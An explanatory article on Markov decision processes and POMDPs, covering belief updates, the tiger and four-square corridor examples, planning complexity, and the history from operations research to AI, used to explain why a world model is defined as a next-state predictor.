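# Partially observable Markov decision processes and the definition of a world model as a next-state predictor

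## Background: agents, states, actions and Markov processes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program uses a numerical reward to learn how to act. In this field, a world model in the narrow sense is a component that takes the state of the world and an action and predicts the next state. A state is a description of the world at one moment. This definition can look thin because it does not mention objects, causes or other people's motives, which are all part of what a person knows about the world.

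The definition of a world model as a next-state predictor comes from the mathematics of the Markov decision process and its extension to worlds that an agent cannot fully see, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a robot's control program or a player in a game. The mathematics is strict about what counts as a "state", and the definition of a world model depends mostly on what that word means.

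### From a Markov chain to a controlled process

A Markov chain is a system that moves randomly among a set of states, one move per time step, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Most of what follows uses a small example from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook. A robot collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a battery whose charge is either high or low. At first, the robot only searches for cans. If the battery is high, a search leaves it high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. If the battery is low, a search leaves it low with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4, the battery runs flat, somebody rescues the robot, and the next step begins with a full charge. The textbook uses letters for these probabilities, and the numbers here are arbitrary. The two states and four probabilities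 fully define a Markov chain, in which the robot makes no choices.

If the robot can choose its actions, the chain becomes a controlled Markov process. The robot can search, wait for someone to bring it a can, or, when the battery is low, drive home to recharge. The probability of each next charge level depends on the action and the present level. The process is defined by a set S of states, a set A of actions and a transition function T. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For the robot, T(low, search, low) = 0.6 and T(low, recharge, high) = 1. For any state and action, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1.

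T returns a probability for every possible next state, not a single next state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) also writes the next state as a function of the present state, the action and a random noise term, which is closer to the loose phrase "state and action in, next state out". The two forms describe the same process, because averaging over the noise gives the probabilities T.

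### The Markov property

What makes these processes "Markov" is a condition on the state. Given the present state and the present action, earlier states and actions add nothing to the prediction of the next state:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\dots,s_0,a_0)$$

Under the Markov condition, the past can strongly affect the future, but only through its effect on the present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, the positions of the counters and whose turn it is determine the probabilities of everything that follows. Someone who arrives halfway through can therefore predict the rest of the game as well as someone who watched every throw.

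Now take a ball that rolls across a table, and let the state be its position alone. A photograph shows the ball in the middle. Will it be further left or further right a tenth of a second later? The photograph cannot settle this, and an earlier photograph could. Without friction, and with equal time steps, the next position is

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t-x_{t-1}$$

and the old position sits right there in the formula, so the Markov property fails. Put the velocity into the state and the property returns. The next position is now $x_t+v_t\,\Delta t$, the velocity stays as it was unless someone pushes the ball (which would be an action), and the earlier photograph has nothing left to contribute. The ball behaves the same way in both cases. Only the description of it has changed.

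*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the Markov property as a demand on how one describes the world, rather than a limit on which worlds qualify. Anything in the past that still affects what happens next has to show up in the state. If something is missing, the state was poorly chosen.

Murphy notes in a footnote that the Markov assumption loses no generality, because one can always enlarge the state to include the whole past. But such a state gets longer at every step and never occurs twice, so nobody could learn what tends to follow it by counting. In practice, one wants a small state that still has the Markov property. For a real ball with some spin, on a table that isn't quite level, most people would accept a state that has the property approximately.

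### Reward, return and value

A controlled Markov process describes what can happen and how likely it is, but not how desirable it is. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a numerical reward at each step, and the agent's goal is to maximize the long-run total. Kaelbling and colleagues write an MDP as (S, A, T, R), where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The can-collecting robot earns 1 for each can and loses 3 each time somebody has to rescue it. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one. The whole MDP then fits in a small table, which leaves out transitions that never happen.

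| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.8 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.6 | 2 |
| low | search | high (after a rescue) | 0.4 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

The rewards here also depend on the next state, so R(s, a) is their average, weighted by the probability of each next state. For example, searching on a low battery has an expected reward of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. Sutton and Barto prefer to combine transitions and rewards in a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r. Summing p over all rewards gives T.

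An agent that runs for a long time needs some way to add its rewards up. The usual total is the discounted return,

$$G_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma\,r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\cdots$$

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy gives it two jobs. It keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends: with γ below 1, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). It also favours speed. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and for 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0 only the very next reward counts.

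γ can also be read as the chance that the run continues at each step, rather than as a measure of impatience. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum for a run that has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. In an example of Murphy's, with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a lifetime of about two seconds. On either reading, γ is part of the task that somebody has set, like the reward, and doesn't affect how the battery drains.

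A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or a probability for each action. Its value function gives, for every state, the discounted return to expect from starting there and following the policy from then on. For a policy π that picks a single action π(s) in each state, the values satisfy

$$V_\pi(s)=R(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_\pi(s')$$

In words: the value of a state is the reward to expect now plus the discounted value of wherever the world goes next.

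We can solve this by hand because there are only two states. With γ = 0.9, we compare three policies that all search when the battery is high. The value of starting with a high battery is 14.4 if the robot also searches when the battery is low, and 16.9 if it drives home to recharge instead. The value is 13.6 if it waits when the battery is low, because the battery then never recovers. Recharging is therefore the best action on a low battery, although it earns no immediate reward and waiting earns 1. An agent that considered only the next reward would wait, and so would follow the worst of the three policies.

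Recharging is useful only because of the state it leads to, which the equation accounts for through the term T. The only facts about the world in the equation are the rewards and the probability of each next state. This is a good part of the reason people in this field define a world model as a next-state predictor.

Once the policy is fixed, there is no choice of action left to make. Ronald Ortner notes that each policy in an MDP induces a Markov chain. For example, the policy "always search" produces the robot's original chain of four probabilities.

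### The world and a model of it

The transition function is a fact about the world. The battery drains the same way whether or not anyone has measured it. A transition model is an approximation of that function inside an agent or program, and someone has to build it or a procedure has to learn it. In reinforcement learning, as Ortner describes it, the underlying MDP is unknown, so the transition probabilities must be estimated, and the gap between the estimates and the true values causes an error.

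The error can be large even in an office with one robot. Suppose the robot has searched four times on a low battery and the battery has held out each time, which happens with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Estimating T(low, search, low) from these counts gives 1. In this model the robot can search forever without risk, for a return of 20 from either charge level, so the best policy is never to recharge. In the actual office that policy is worth 14.4 from a high battery and 11.3 from a low one, while the policy with recharging is worth 16.9 and 15.3. A few more searches on a low battery would help, but more planning would not, because the policy is already the best one for the model.

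The literature does not consistently use separate terms for the environment's true dynamics and the agent's model of them, which causes a fair amount of confusion. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses "transition model" for the environment's own probabilities, and lists a "model of the environment" as a separate, optional component that represents the agent's understanding. Murphy often uses "world model" for the environment's true dynamics, as in the remark that one can in principle solve for the best policy if the world model is known, but elsewhere uses it for something the agent learns. Readers may therefore need to check which of the two an author means by "the model".

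*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes an agent's transition model as optional. Every MDP has a transition function, but an agent can do without a model of it. Model-free methods look for a good policy by trial and error, without trying to learn how the environment works. Even a perfect model doesn't tell an agent what to do. In Sutton and Barto's example, a person may know exactly what each twist does to a Rubik's cube and still be unable to solve it.

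### The textbook loop

In the standard picture of reinforcement learning, the agent and the world interact in a loop. At time t the agent receives the state and chooses an action. The world then changes, and one step later the agent receives a reward and the new state, and chooses again. A run therefore produces the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, reward, and so on. The agent receives only the state and the reward from the world, and sends back only its actions.

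*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are part of the robot's body. So does the calculation of the reward, because the reward defines the task. In Murphy's most general diagram, the agent instead computes the reward itself by comparing its internal state with a goal, but in Murphy's account of the MDP the environment sends the reward.

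The loop makes a strong assumption that the agent always knows which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues state this explicitly, noting that an agent in an MDP may still be very unsure what its actions will do. The notation makes the assumption easy to miss. Murphy starts with separate symbols for the world's state, the observation that reaches the agent and the agent's internal state, but in the MDP all three become the single letter s. Current definitions still begin from this case. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different work with the same main title as Murphy's, the agent observes the state, and a footnote mentions the setting in which it cannot.

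For the can-collecting robot, the assumption means that the charge meter is never wrong. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, observes that this assumption can limit where the MDP framework applies. Real sensors often violate it. If the meter sometimes shows "high" when the battery is low, its reading is no longer a state with the Markov property. The robot's predictions should then also depend on earlier readings and on how long ago it last recharged, and it can at most assign a probability to each charge level.

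## The POMDP: acting on a state that cannot be seen

Suppose the can-collecting robot's charge meter is right only 80% of the time. The battery drains as before and the rewards are the same, but the robot now sees the meter's reading instead of the state. A partially observable Markov decision process is a Markov decision process plus a description of what the agent observes.

### The six parts

Kaelbling and colleagues write a POMDP as (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). The first four elements have the same meanings as in an MDP. Ω is the set of possible observations, and the observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of receiving observation o after taking action a and landing in state s′.

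| Part | What it does | The robot with the unreliable meter |
|---|---|---|
| S | lists the states | battery high, battery low |
| A | lists the actions | search, wait, recharge |
| T | gives the probability of each next state | T(high, search, low) = 0.2, and so on |
| R | gives the expected reward | R(high, search) = 2, and so on |
| Ω | lists the observations | meter shows "high", meter shows "low" |
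| O | gives the probability of each observation | O(low, a, "high") = 0.2 for every action a |

Spaan describes two sources of partial observability. A sensor can be noisy, like the robot's meter, so that one state produces different readings. Even a perfectly reliable sensor can give the same reading in several states, as when two corridors look alike. The observation function O can represent both cases. If it assigns every state the same observation with probability 1, the observations carry no information about the state.

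An agent that treats its latest observation as the state can perform very badly. Spaan describes a world with two states that look identical. Action 1 moves the agent from state A to state B, action 2 moves it back, and each does nothing in the other state. Suppose a successful move earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns −1, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that could see the state would move successfully at every step, for a return of 10. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation always sees the same thing, so it repeats one action forever unless it chooses at random. At best, repeating one action earns 1 and then loses 1 at every later step, for a return of −8. Choosing by coin toss at each step raises the average return to 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions, for a return of at least 8.

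The alternating agent never receives a useful observation. It can infer its state because action 1 leaves it in state B wherever it started. So an agent's memory of its actions can matter as much as its memory of its observations.

### The belief update

The observation function gives the probability of each observation given the state, here of each reading given the true charge. The robot needs to infer the charge from the reading, which it can do using Bayes' rule.

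Let b(s) be the probability that the agent assigns to state s. These probabilities together are its belief state, b. The agent takes action a and receives observation o, and the new belief in a state s′ is the probability of s′ given all of that:

$$b'(s')=\Pr(s'\mid o,a,b)=\frac{\Pr(o\mid s',a,b)\,\Pr(s'\mid a,b)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

Once the new state and the action are fixed, the old belief makes no difference to the observation, so the first factor in the numerator is just O(s′, a, o). For the other factor, the agent may have started in any state s, so one adds up the chances of reaching s′ from each, weighted by the old belief. This gives

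$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all s′, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot is certain that its battery is high, and it searches. By T, the battery is then high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. If the meter shows "high", the numerators are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for high and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for low, so the belief in a high battery rises to 0.64/0.68, or 94%. If the meter shows "low", the numerators are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for high and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for low, so the belief falls to 50%. The meter is right four times out of five, which offsets the four-to-one odds in favor of high before the reading.

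This update takes in the action and the observation, but not the reward. A robot that has just lost 3 points could infer that somebody rescued it, but it can use that fact in the update only if the model includes the rescue among the observations.

### Four squares and a goal

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a goal on square 3. The agent can see only whether it is on the goal, so squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same. It can try to move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is.

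The agent starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east and does not see the goal.

| Square | Ways of arriving there | Before looking | After seeing no goal | Divided by 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.333 from square 1 (against the wall) + 0.1 × 0.333 from square 2 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.333 from square 1 + 0.1 × 0 from square 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
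| 3 | 0.9 × 0.333 from square 2 + 0.1 × 0.333 from square 4 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0 from square 3 + 0.9 × 0.333 from square 4 (against the wall) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The third column is the prediction from T alone. In the fourth column, O rules out square 3, because an agent on the goal would have seen it. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing each by that sum gives the new belief.

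The agent moves east again, and again it sees no goal.

| Square | Ways of arriving there | Before looking | After seeing no goal | Divided by 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.100 + 0.1 × 0.450 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.100 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.450 + 0.1 × 0.450 | 0.450 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.736 |

The agent has seen only blank squares, but it is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, because if it had started on square 1 or 2, two moves east would probably have taken it onto the goal at some point. It should now move west, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.736 + 0.1 × 0.164, or 68%, compared with 22% for another move east. A rule based only on the current observation would have to choose the same action on every blank square.

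The belief never becomes completely certain, because any of the moves may have failed, and it can also become less certain over time. Spaan gives the example of a robot in a circular corridor with 26 positions and three identical doors. Once the robot has seen a door after each of two moves, it can infer its position fairly well from the spacing of the doors. When it then moves on and sees plain corridor, which fits most positions, the uncertainty in how far it rolled spreads the belief out again.

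### Why the belief is enough

An agent that keeps only its belief forgets a great deal: which actions it took, what it saw and in what order. None of this would help it if its belief is correct. Take any sequence of future actions. The chance of any particular future, given the history, is

$$\Pr(\text{future}\mid\text{history})=\sum_{s}\Pr(\text{future}\mid s)\,b(s)$$

By the Markov property, the history can affect the forecast only through the probabilities b(s). The agent can compute its next belief from the present belief, the next action and the next observation, so it never has to return to the history. Two agents with the same belief face the same prospects, even if their histories differ. Statisticians call a summary like the belief a sufficient statistic.

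The argument requires T, O and the initial belief to be correct. If the robot assumes that its meter is right 80% of the time and the true figure is 60%, the number it computes is no longer the probability of a high battery given the history, and the history may contain useful information that the number does not.

The single most probable state is an inadequate summary. After one move east in the corridor, squares 2 and 4 are equally probable, at 0.450 each. Even without a tie, an agent that is only 51% sure of the state should often act differently from one that is 99% sure, for example by stopping to read a sign.

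The sequence of observations in a POMDP generally does not have the Markov property, but Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, states the theorem that the sequence of beliefs does. We can therefore turn a POMDP into an ordinary MDP that has the same actions and uses beliefs as its states. A belief, an action and an observation together determine the next belief, so the only uncertainty in a transition is which observation will come. From the starting belief in the corridor, a move east leads to (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450) with probability two thirds and to (0, 0, 1, 0), certainty of being on the goal, with probability one third.

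The reward for a belief is the average of the ordinary rewards, weighted by the belief:

$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_{s}b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, since the agent seems to earn a reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. This is harmless if the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model, because then a belief of 0.9 in a good state means that the agent is in that state nine times out of ten. If the model is wrong, ρ can be wrong too, and the agent may choose actions that lead it to believe it is in a good state when it is not.

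The conversion makes the number of states infinite. The battery has two charge levels, but the robot's belief that the charge is "high" can be any number from 0 to 1. The best policy therefore can't be written as a table with one action per state, as it can in an ordinary MDP.

### The tiger problem

In the corridor, the agent learned where it was as a by-product of walking. Kaelbling and colleagues use another small problem to show an action that is useful only for the information it provides. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game starts again.

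Listening leaves the tiger where it is under T and only subtracts a point under R, so an agent that could see the state would never listen.

At the start the agent believes that the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. The belief in "left" becomes

$$\frac{0.85\times0.5}{0.85\times0.5+0.15\times0.5}=0.85$$

and if it listens again and hears the tiger on the left again,

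$$\frac{0.85\times0.85}{0.85\times0.85+0.15\times0.15}=\frac{0.7225}{0.745}\approx0.970$$

If p is the belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

| What the agent has heard | Belief in "left" | Expected reward of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.970 | 6.7 |
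| left, left, left | 0.995 | 9.4 |

Opening a door after one sound is a mistake, even though the sound is quite good evidence, because the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the prize. Listening again carries a penalty of 1, and if the second sound matches the first, the expected reward of opening a door rises from −6.5 to 6.7. If it doesn't match, the two sounds cancel and the belief returns to 0.5, as if the agent had heard nothing. Because the belief is sufficient, the agent doesn't need to remember that it once heard the tiger on each side.

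For an agent that plays indefinitely with discounted rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best policy is to keep listening until one side is two sounds ahead, then open the other door. A short calculation shows why waiting for a lead of three is worse. It raises the average reward per door from 4.0 to 5.2, after subtracting the penalty for listening, but it also raises the average number of steps per door from 3.7 to 5.2, so the average reward per step falls from 1.08 to 0.98. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the reliability of the agent's hearing from 85% to 65%, the best policy required a larger lead of five.

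The best action also depends on how many steps are left. On the last step, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the door is safe. Opening a door that is safe with probability p has an expected reward of 110p − 100, which equals the listening reward of −1 at p = 0.9. If p is between 10% and 90%, the agent should listen even though it will never use the information, because opening either door has a lower expected reward. With two steps left, it should listen whatever it believes, because opening a door would reset the game and leave it with no information for the final step.

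The formalism treats listening like any other action. Kaelbling and colleagues regard this as a strength, since most actions both change the world and reveal something about it. A robot that drives into a dead end, for example, has moved and also found out where it is. The best policy accounts for both effects without a separate bonus for gathering information.

### The shape of the value function

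The last-step rule for the tiger comes from comparing three straight lines. If p is again the belief in "left", opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100, opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110p, and listening is worth −1. The best achievable value at each p is the highest of the three lines. This value falls from 10 at p = 0 to −1 at p = 0.1, stays flat until p = 0.9, and climbs back to 10 at p = 1.

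The same thing happens with any finite number of steps. A plan for t steps is a tree that names a first action, then another action for each possible observation, and so on. In any given state, a tree has a definite expected reward. Its value for a belief is the average of those rewards weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of b. There are finitely many trees, so the best value at each belief is the highest of finitely many linear functions. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) concluded in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that, with finitely many steps to go, the best value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. "Convex" means here that the graph sags in the middle and rises towards the corners, where the agent is certain of the state. Knowing more never lowers the value, and the depth of the sag limits how much reward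 an agent should give up for information.

This makes exact solutions possible, because a finite list of vectors describes the function over infinitely many beliefs, with one vector for each tree that is best for some belief. The tiger problem has 27 two-step trees, and only five of them are best for some belief. But the number of trees grows quickly, to 2,187 with three steps and more than 14 million with four. Algorithms discard useless trees as they go, which helps a lot but not always enough. In the late 1990s, Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* put the limit for exact updates at about ten or fifteen states, actions or observations.

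If the process never ends and rewards are discounted, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces. Solving a long enough finite problem approximates it as closely as one likes. Sometimes, as with the tiger, the best policy for the endless process needs very little memory. An agent that follows the two-sound rule only has to track which side it has heard more often and by how much, without computing any probabilities as it acts. For other problems, Kaelbling and colleagues note, no controller with a finite memory is optimal.

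### How hard planning is

A much faster algorithm for the general problem almost certainly does not exist. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) compared the difficulty of finding the best policy when the state can be seen and when it cannot. The computing time for an MDP grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but with partial observations and a finite number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems. Even after unlimited computing in advance, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out a best policy step by step.

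The exact statement depends on how one measures the problem's size. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) write the number of steps in unary, so a horizon of 1,000 steps counts as 1,000 symbols of input rather than four digits.

Planning is easier for an agent that sees nothing than for one that sees a little. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that the problem without observations is NP-complete, meaning that solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A blind agent's plan is just a list of actions, which can be checked quickly. With observations, the plan branches at every step, and writing it down may take exponentially long.

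Without a limit on the number of steps, planning is undecidable. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) proves that no algorithm can take an arbitrary POMDP and a target value and always determine correctly whether some policy beats the target. This holds for discounted and undiscounted rewards. The proof uses a probabilistic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of letters and moves at random between a few states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. The problem is to determine whether some string brings the machine to an accepting state with more than a given probability. If the letters are treated as actions, this is the planning problem of an agent that receives no observations and may stop at any time. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*,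 shows that the problem is undecidable even for a seven-state machine in which everything except the starting probabilities is fixed in advance.

When rewards are discounted, an algorithm can compute the best value to any desired accuracy, so it can eventually tell whether that value lies above or below the target unless the two are exactly equal. The problem is undecidable only because of that exception. In practice, the growth of the finite problem is a bigger obstacle. If an agent plans over histories, their number grows exponentially with time. Planning over a grid of beliefs avoids this but requires a very large grid. If probabilities vary in steps of one tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs over two states, 286 over four and about 20 million over twenty.

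These results concern the worst case, and many researchers look for conditions that make planning easier. The most natural condition is that observations are reasonably informative. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some method of guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The four-square corridor is ⅓-decodable, because an agent on a blank square can pick one of the three blank squares at random. Guessing at random among S states is right with probability 1/S, so the condition is meaningful only if ρ doesn't shrink as S grows.

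For any fixed ρ, their algorithm finds a policy within a chosen error of the best one in quasipolynomial time, roughly n to the power log n, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. At least one of the agent's last few guesses was very probably right. The agent doesn't know which, so it keeps a probability for each, along with its recent actions and observations, and this takes much less space than the full belief. A much faster algorithm is probably impossible, because earlier work showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some problems of this kind can't be solved in polynomial time, even approximately.

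*Revelations* (2024) identifies classes of POMDPs in which many questions about endless processes become decidable. In one of these classes, as Bovy and colleagues describe it, every state has some chance of producing an observation that no other state produces. Bovy and colleagues also show that finite-horizon planning is still PSPACE-hard in this class.

### What a POMDP is not

Monahan pictures an MDP as a frog that jumps between lily pads, and a POMDP as the same pond in fog. Three other models involve different complications but are easy to confuse with the POMDP.

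In a hidden Markov model, an observer receives signals that depend on the state of a Markov chain and tries to infer that state, but has no actions to choose. Monahan builds the POMDP from this model, starting with an unseen "core process" and the messages it emits, then adding actions and rewards. The belief update for a hidden Markov model is the one above with the action left out. Conversely, fixing the whole sequence of actions in a POMDP turns it into a hidden Markov model, possibly with probabilities that vary over time. For example, an agent in the tiger problem that only listens is observing a Markov chain whose state never changes.

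An MDP is a POMDP in which each state has its own observation. After every step the belief puts probability 1 on a single state, so the state itself can replace the belief. Bovy and colleagues accordingly treat MDPs as a special case of POMDPs. They place the "blind MDP", in which every state gives the same observation, at the opposite extreme. Spaan's two-state world is an example of a blind MDP.

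For world models, it matters most not to confuse a POMDP with a problem in which the transition function is unknown. A frog faces that second problem in clear weather on a pond where it has never jumped before. In a POMDP, as Monahan stresses, the decision-maker knows every element of the process, including T and O, and is uncertain only about the current state. Spaan likewise notes that an agent can't compute beliefs without both functions. Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and list "the acquisition of a world model" among the topics their paper doesn't address. So the agent in a textbook POMDP already has a perfect transition model, which it uses to work out what state it is in.

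One can sometimes treat uncertainty about the transition function T as uncertainty about the state. Suppose the can-collecting robot can read its charge perfectly but doesn't know whether its battery is new or old. On a low charge, a new battery survives a search with probability 0.8 and an old one with probability 0.4. If the state includes both the charge and the battery type, the problem becomes a POMDP with four states. The type never changes, and no sensor shows it. If the robot starts at 50% for each type and the battery survives one search on a low charge, the belief in a new battery rises to 0.8/1.2, or 67%. If it survives a second such search, the belief rises to 80%. The robot is learning its transition function by ordinary belief updates.

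This works only if the robot can list the candidates and give each a starting probability. If it has a list but no probabilities, it can instead look for the policy that does best in the worst case. Bovy and colleagues study this problem, which can be hard even when the robot can see the state. Finding the best policy for one known MDP takes polynomial time. With a finite list of possible MDPs and a fixed number of steps, finding the policy with the best worst case is PSPACE-complete, as is finding the best policy for a POMDP over a fixed number of steps.

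## Where POMDPs and world models came from

Electrical engineers, control theorists and operations researchers developed the POMDP about thirty years before AI researchers took it up. The term "world model" has a separate history, and in early AI it meant a description of the present situation rather than a predictor of the next one. Many accounts instead present the POMDP as a product of reinforcement learning. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), for example, links it to that field's textbooks and places the original definition of "world model" in the same tradition.

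### Noisy channels and worn machines

Monahan's 1982 survey begins its history with statistics and control theory. Abraham Wald's sequential sampling, from the 1940s, is an early problem related to the POMDP. An inspector tests items from a batch one at a time, and after each test accepts the batch, rejects it or tests another item. The hidden state is the quality of the batch, which never changes. This is much like a single round of the tiger problem, with tests instead of listening.

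Monahan credits Albert Shiryaev and Eugene Dynkin with the first studies of how to control a random process with incomplete information about its state. Drake's 1962 doctoral thesis in electrical engineering at MIT, *Observation of a Markov process through a noisy channel*, contained the first explicit POMDP. It is not clear who was first. The works by Shiryaev and Dynkin that Monahan cites date from 1966 and 1965, after Drake's thesis, but the 1966 work is a translation.

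The term "noisy channel" in Drake's title comes from communication engineering, where it means a line that sometimes garbles the signal. Drake's thesis adviser was Ronald Howard. The frog that jumps between lily pads comes from Howard's 1960 book on Markov processes, and Monahan's survey added the fog to that example.

In control theory, Charlotte Striebel proved in 1965 that the belief is a sufficient statistic for a wide class of control problems. Masanao Aoki and Karl Johan Åström formulated POMDPs with a finite number of steps at about the same time. The IBM Nordic Laboratory issued Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information* (1964) as a technical paper, and a mathematics journal published Åström (1965) under nearly the same title.

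The typical application was a machine that wears out. Each day, a factory manager can let the machine run, inspect it or repair it, but cannot tell from the outside whether it is still in good condition. Suppose a good machine goes bad with probability 0.1 per day, and the manager learns nothing without an inspection. The manager's belief that the machine is bad then rises from 10% one day after a repair to 41% after five days and 65% after ten. As this belief rises, an inspection becomes worth its price, and eventually it makes more sense to repair the machine without inspecting it.

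Monahan traces this problem to a 1952 paper by Girshick and Rubin, ten years before Drake's thesis. They guessed the form of the best policy, but a later counterexample proved them wrong. In 1971 Sheldon Ross showed that, if the machine has two conditions and inspections are perfectly reliable, the best policy divides the manager's belief that the machine is bad into at most four zones. As that belief rises from 0 to 1, the best action changes from leaving the machine alone to inspecting it, then to leaving it alone again, and finally to repairing it.

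The second "leave it alone" zone is possible because the value function is convex. Inspecting reveals the exact state, so its value is a straight line in the belief. The value of repairing is also a straight line. A straight line that never rises above a convex curve can touch it only along one unbroken stretch. Inspecting and repairing are therefore each optimal on one interval, and doing nothing is optimal everywhere else, which can include a gap between them.

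If the information is imperfect, the policy can be even less regular. Monahan studied a decision-maker who can take a reward of uncertain quality now, pay for a test, or wait for the next reward. As the probability that the current reward is good rises from 0 to 1, the best choice can switch five times: wait, test, wait, test, wait, take.

In his 1971 Stanford thesis, Edward Sondik developed general algorithms for computing the best policy. Monahan describes him as the first to address and resolve the computational difficulties of POMDPs. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, which Sondik wrote with Richard Smallwood, again uses machine maintenance as its example.

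Other applications in the survey include the timing of company audits, the search for a moving object, questionnaires that people may not answer truthfully, and computers that share a communication channel. The survey also includes a model of a pupil's learning, published by Smallwood in 1971, in which a teacher can show an item with its answer, which may teach the pupil something, or ask for a response, which may not reflect what the pupil knows. Research on processes with unknown transition probabilities is closer to reinforcement learning, but Monahan treats it as a separate literature, "only indirectly related" to POMDPs.

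### How the POMDP reached AI

In 1994, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* presented the POMDP to AI researchers as an approach from operations research. AI already had planning programs that used logics of knowledge to reason about missing information. But these programs assumed that every action has a definite result, which is often false for a robot whose wheels slip. The POMDP allows for uncertain results as well as missing information.

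Like the earlier literature, the paper deals with planning from a known model, not with learning. Its main contribution is a faster algorithm called Witness. The algorithm keeps a list of vectors that approximates the value function, and searches for a belief, called a witness, at which the approximation is wrong. It then adds the vector that corrects the value there, and stops when it can find no more witnesses.

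The largest problem Cassandra and colleagues tried had 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and their program solved it in less than half an hour. The solution was a diagram with only four nodes, each with an action to take and the next node for each observation. For comparison, Monahan mentions a 1973 program that needed 110 seconds for a maintenance problem with two states and two actions. Faster computers must account for part of the difference.

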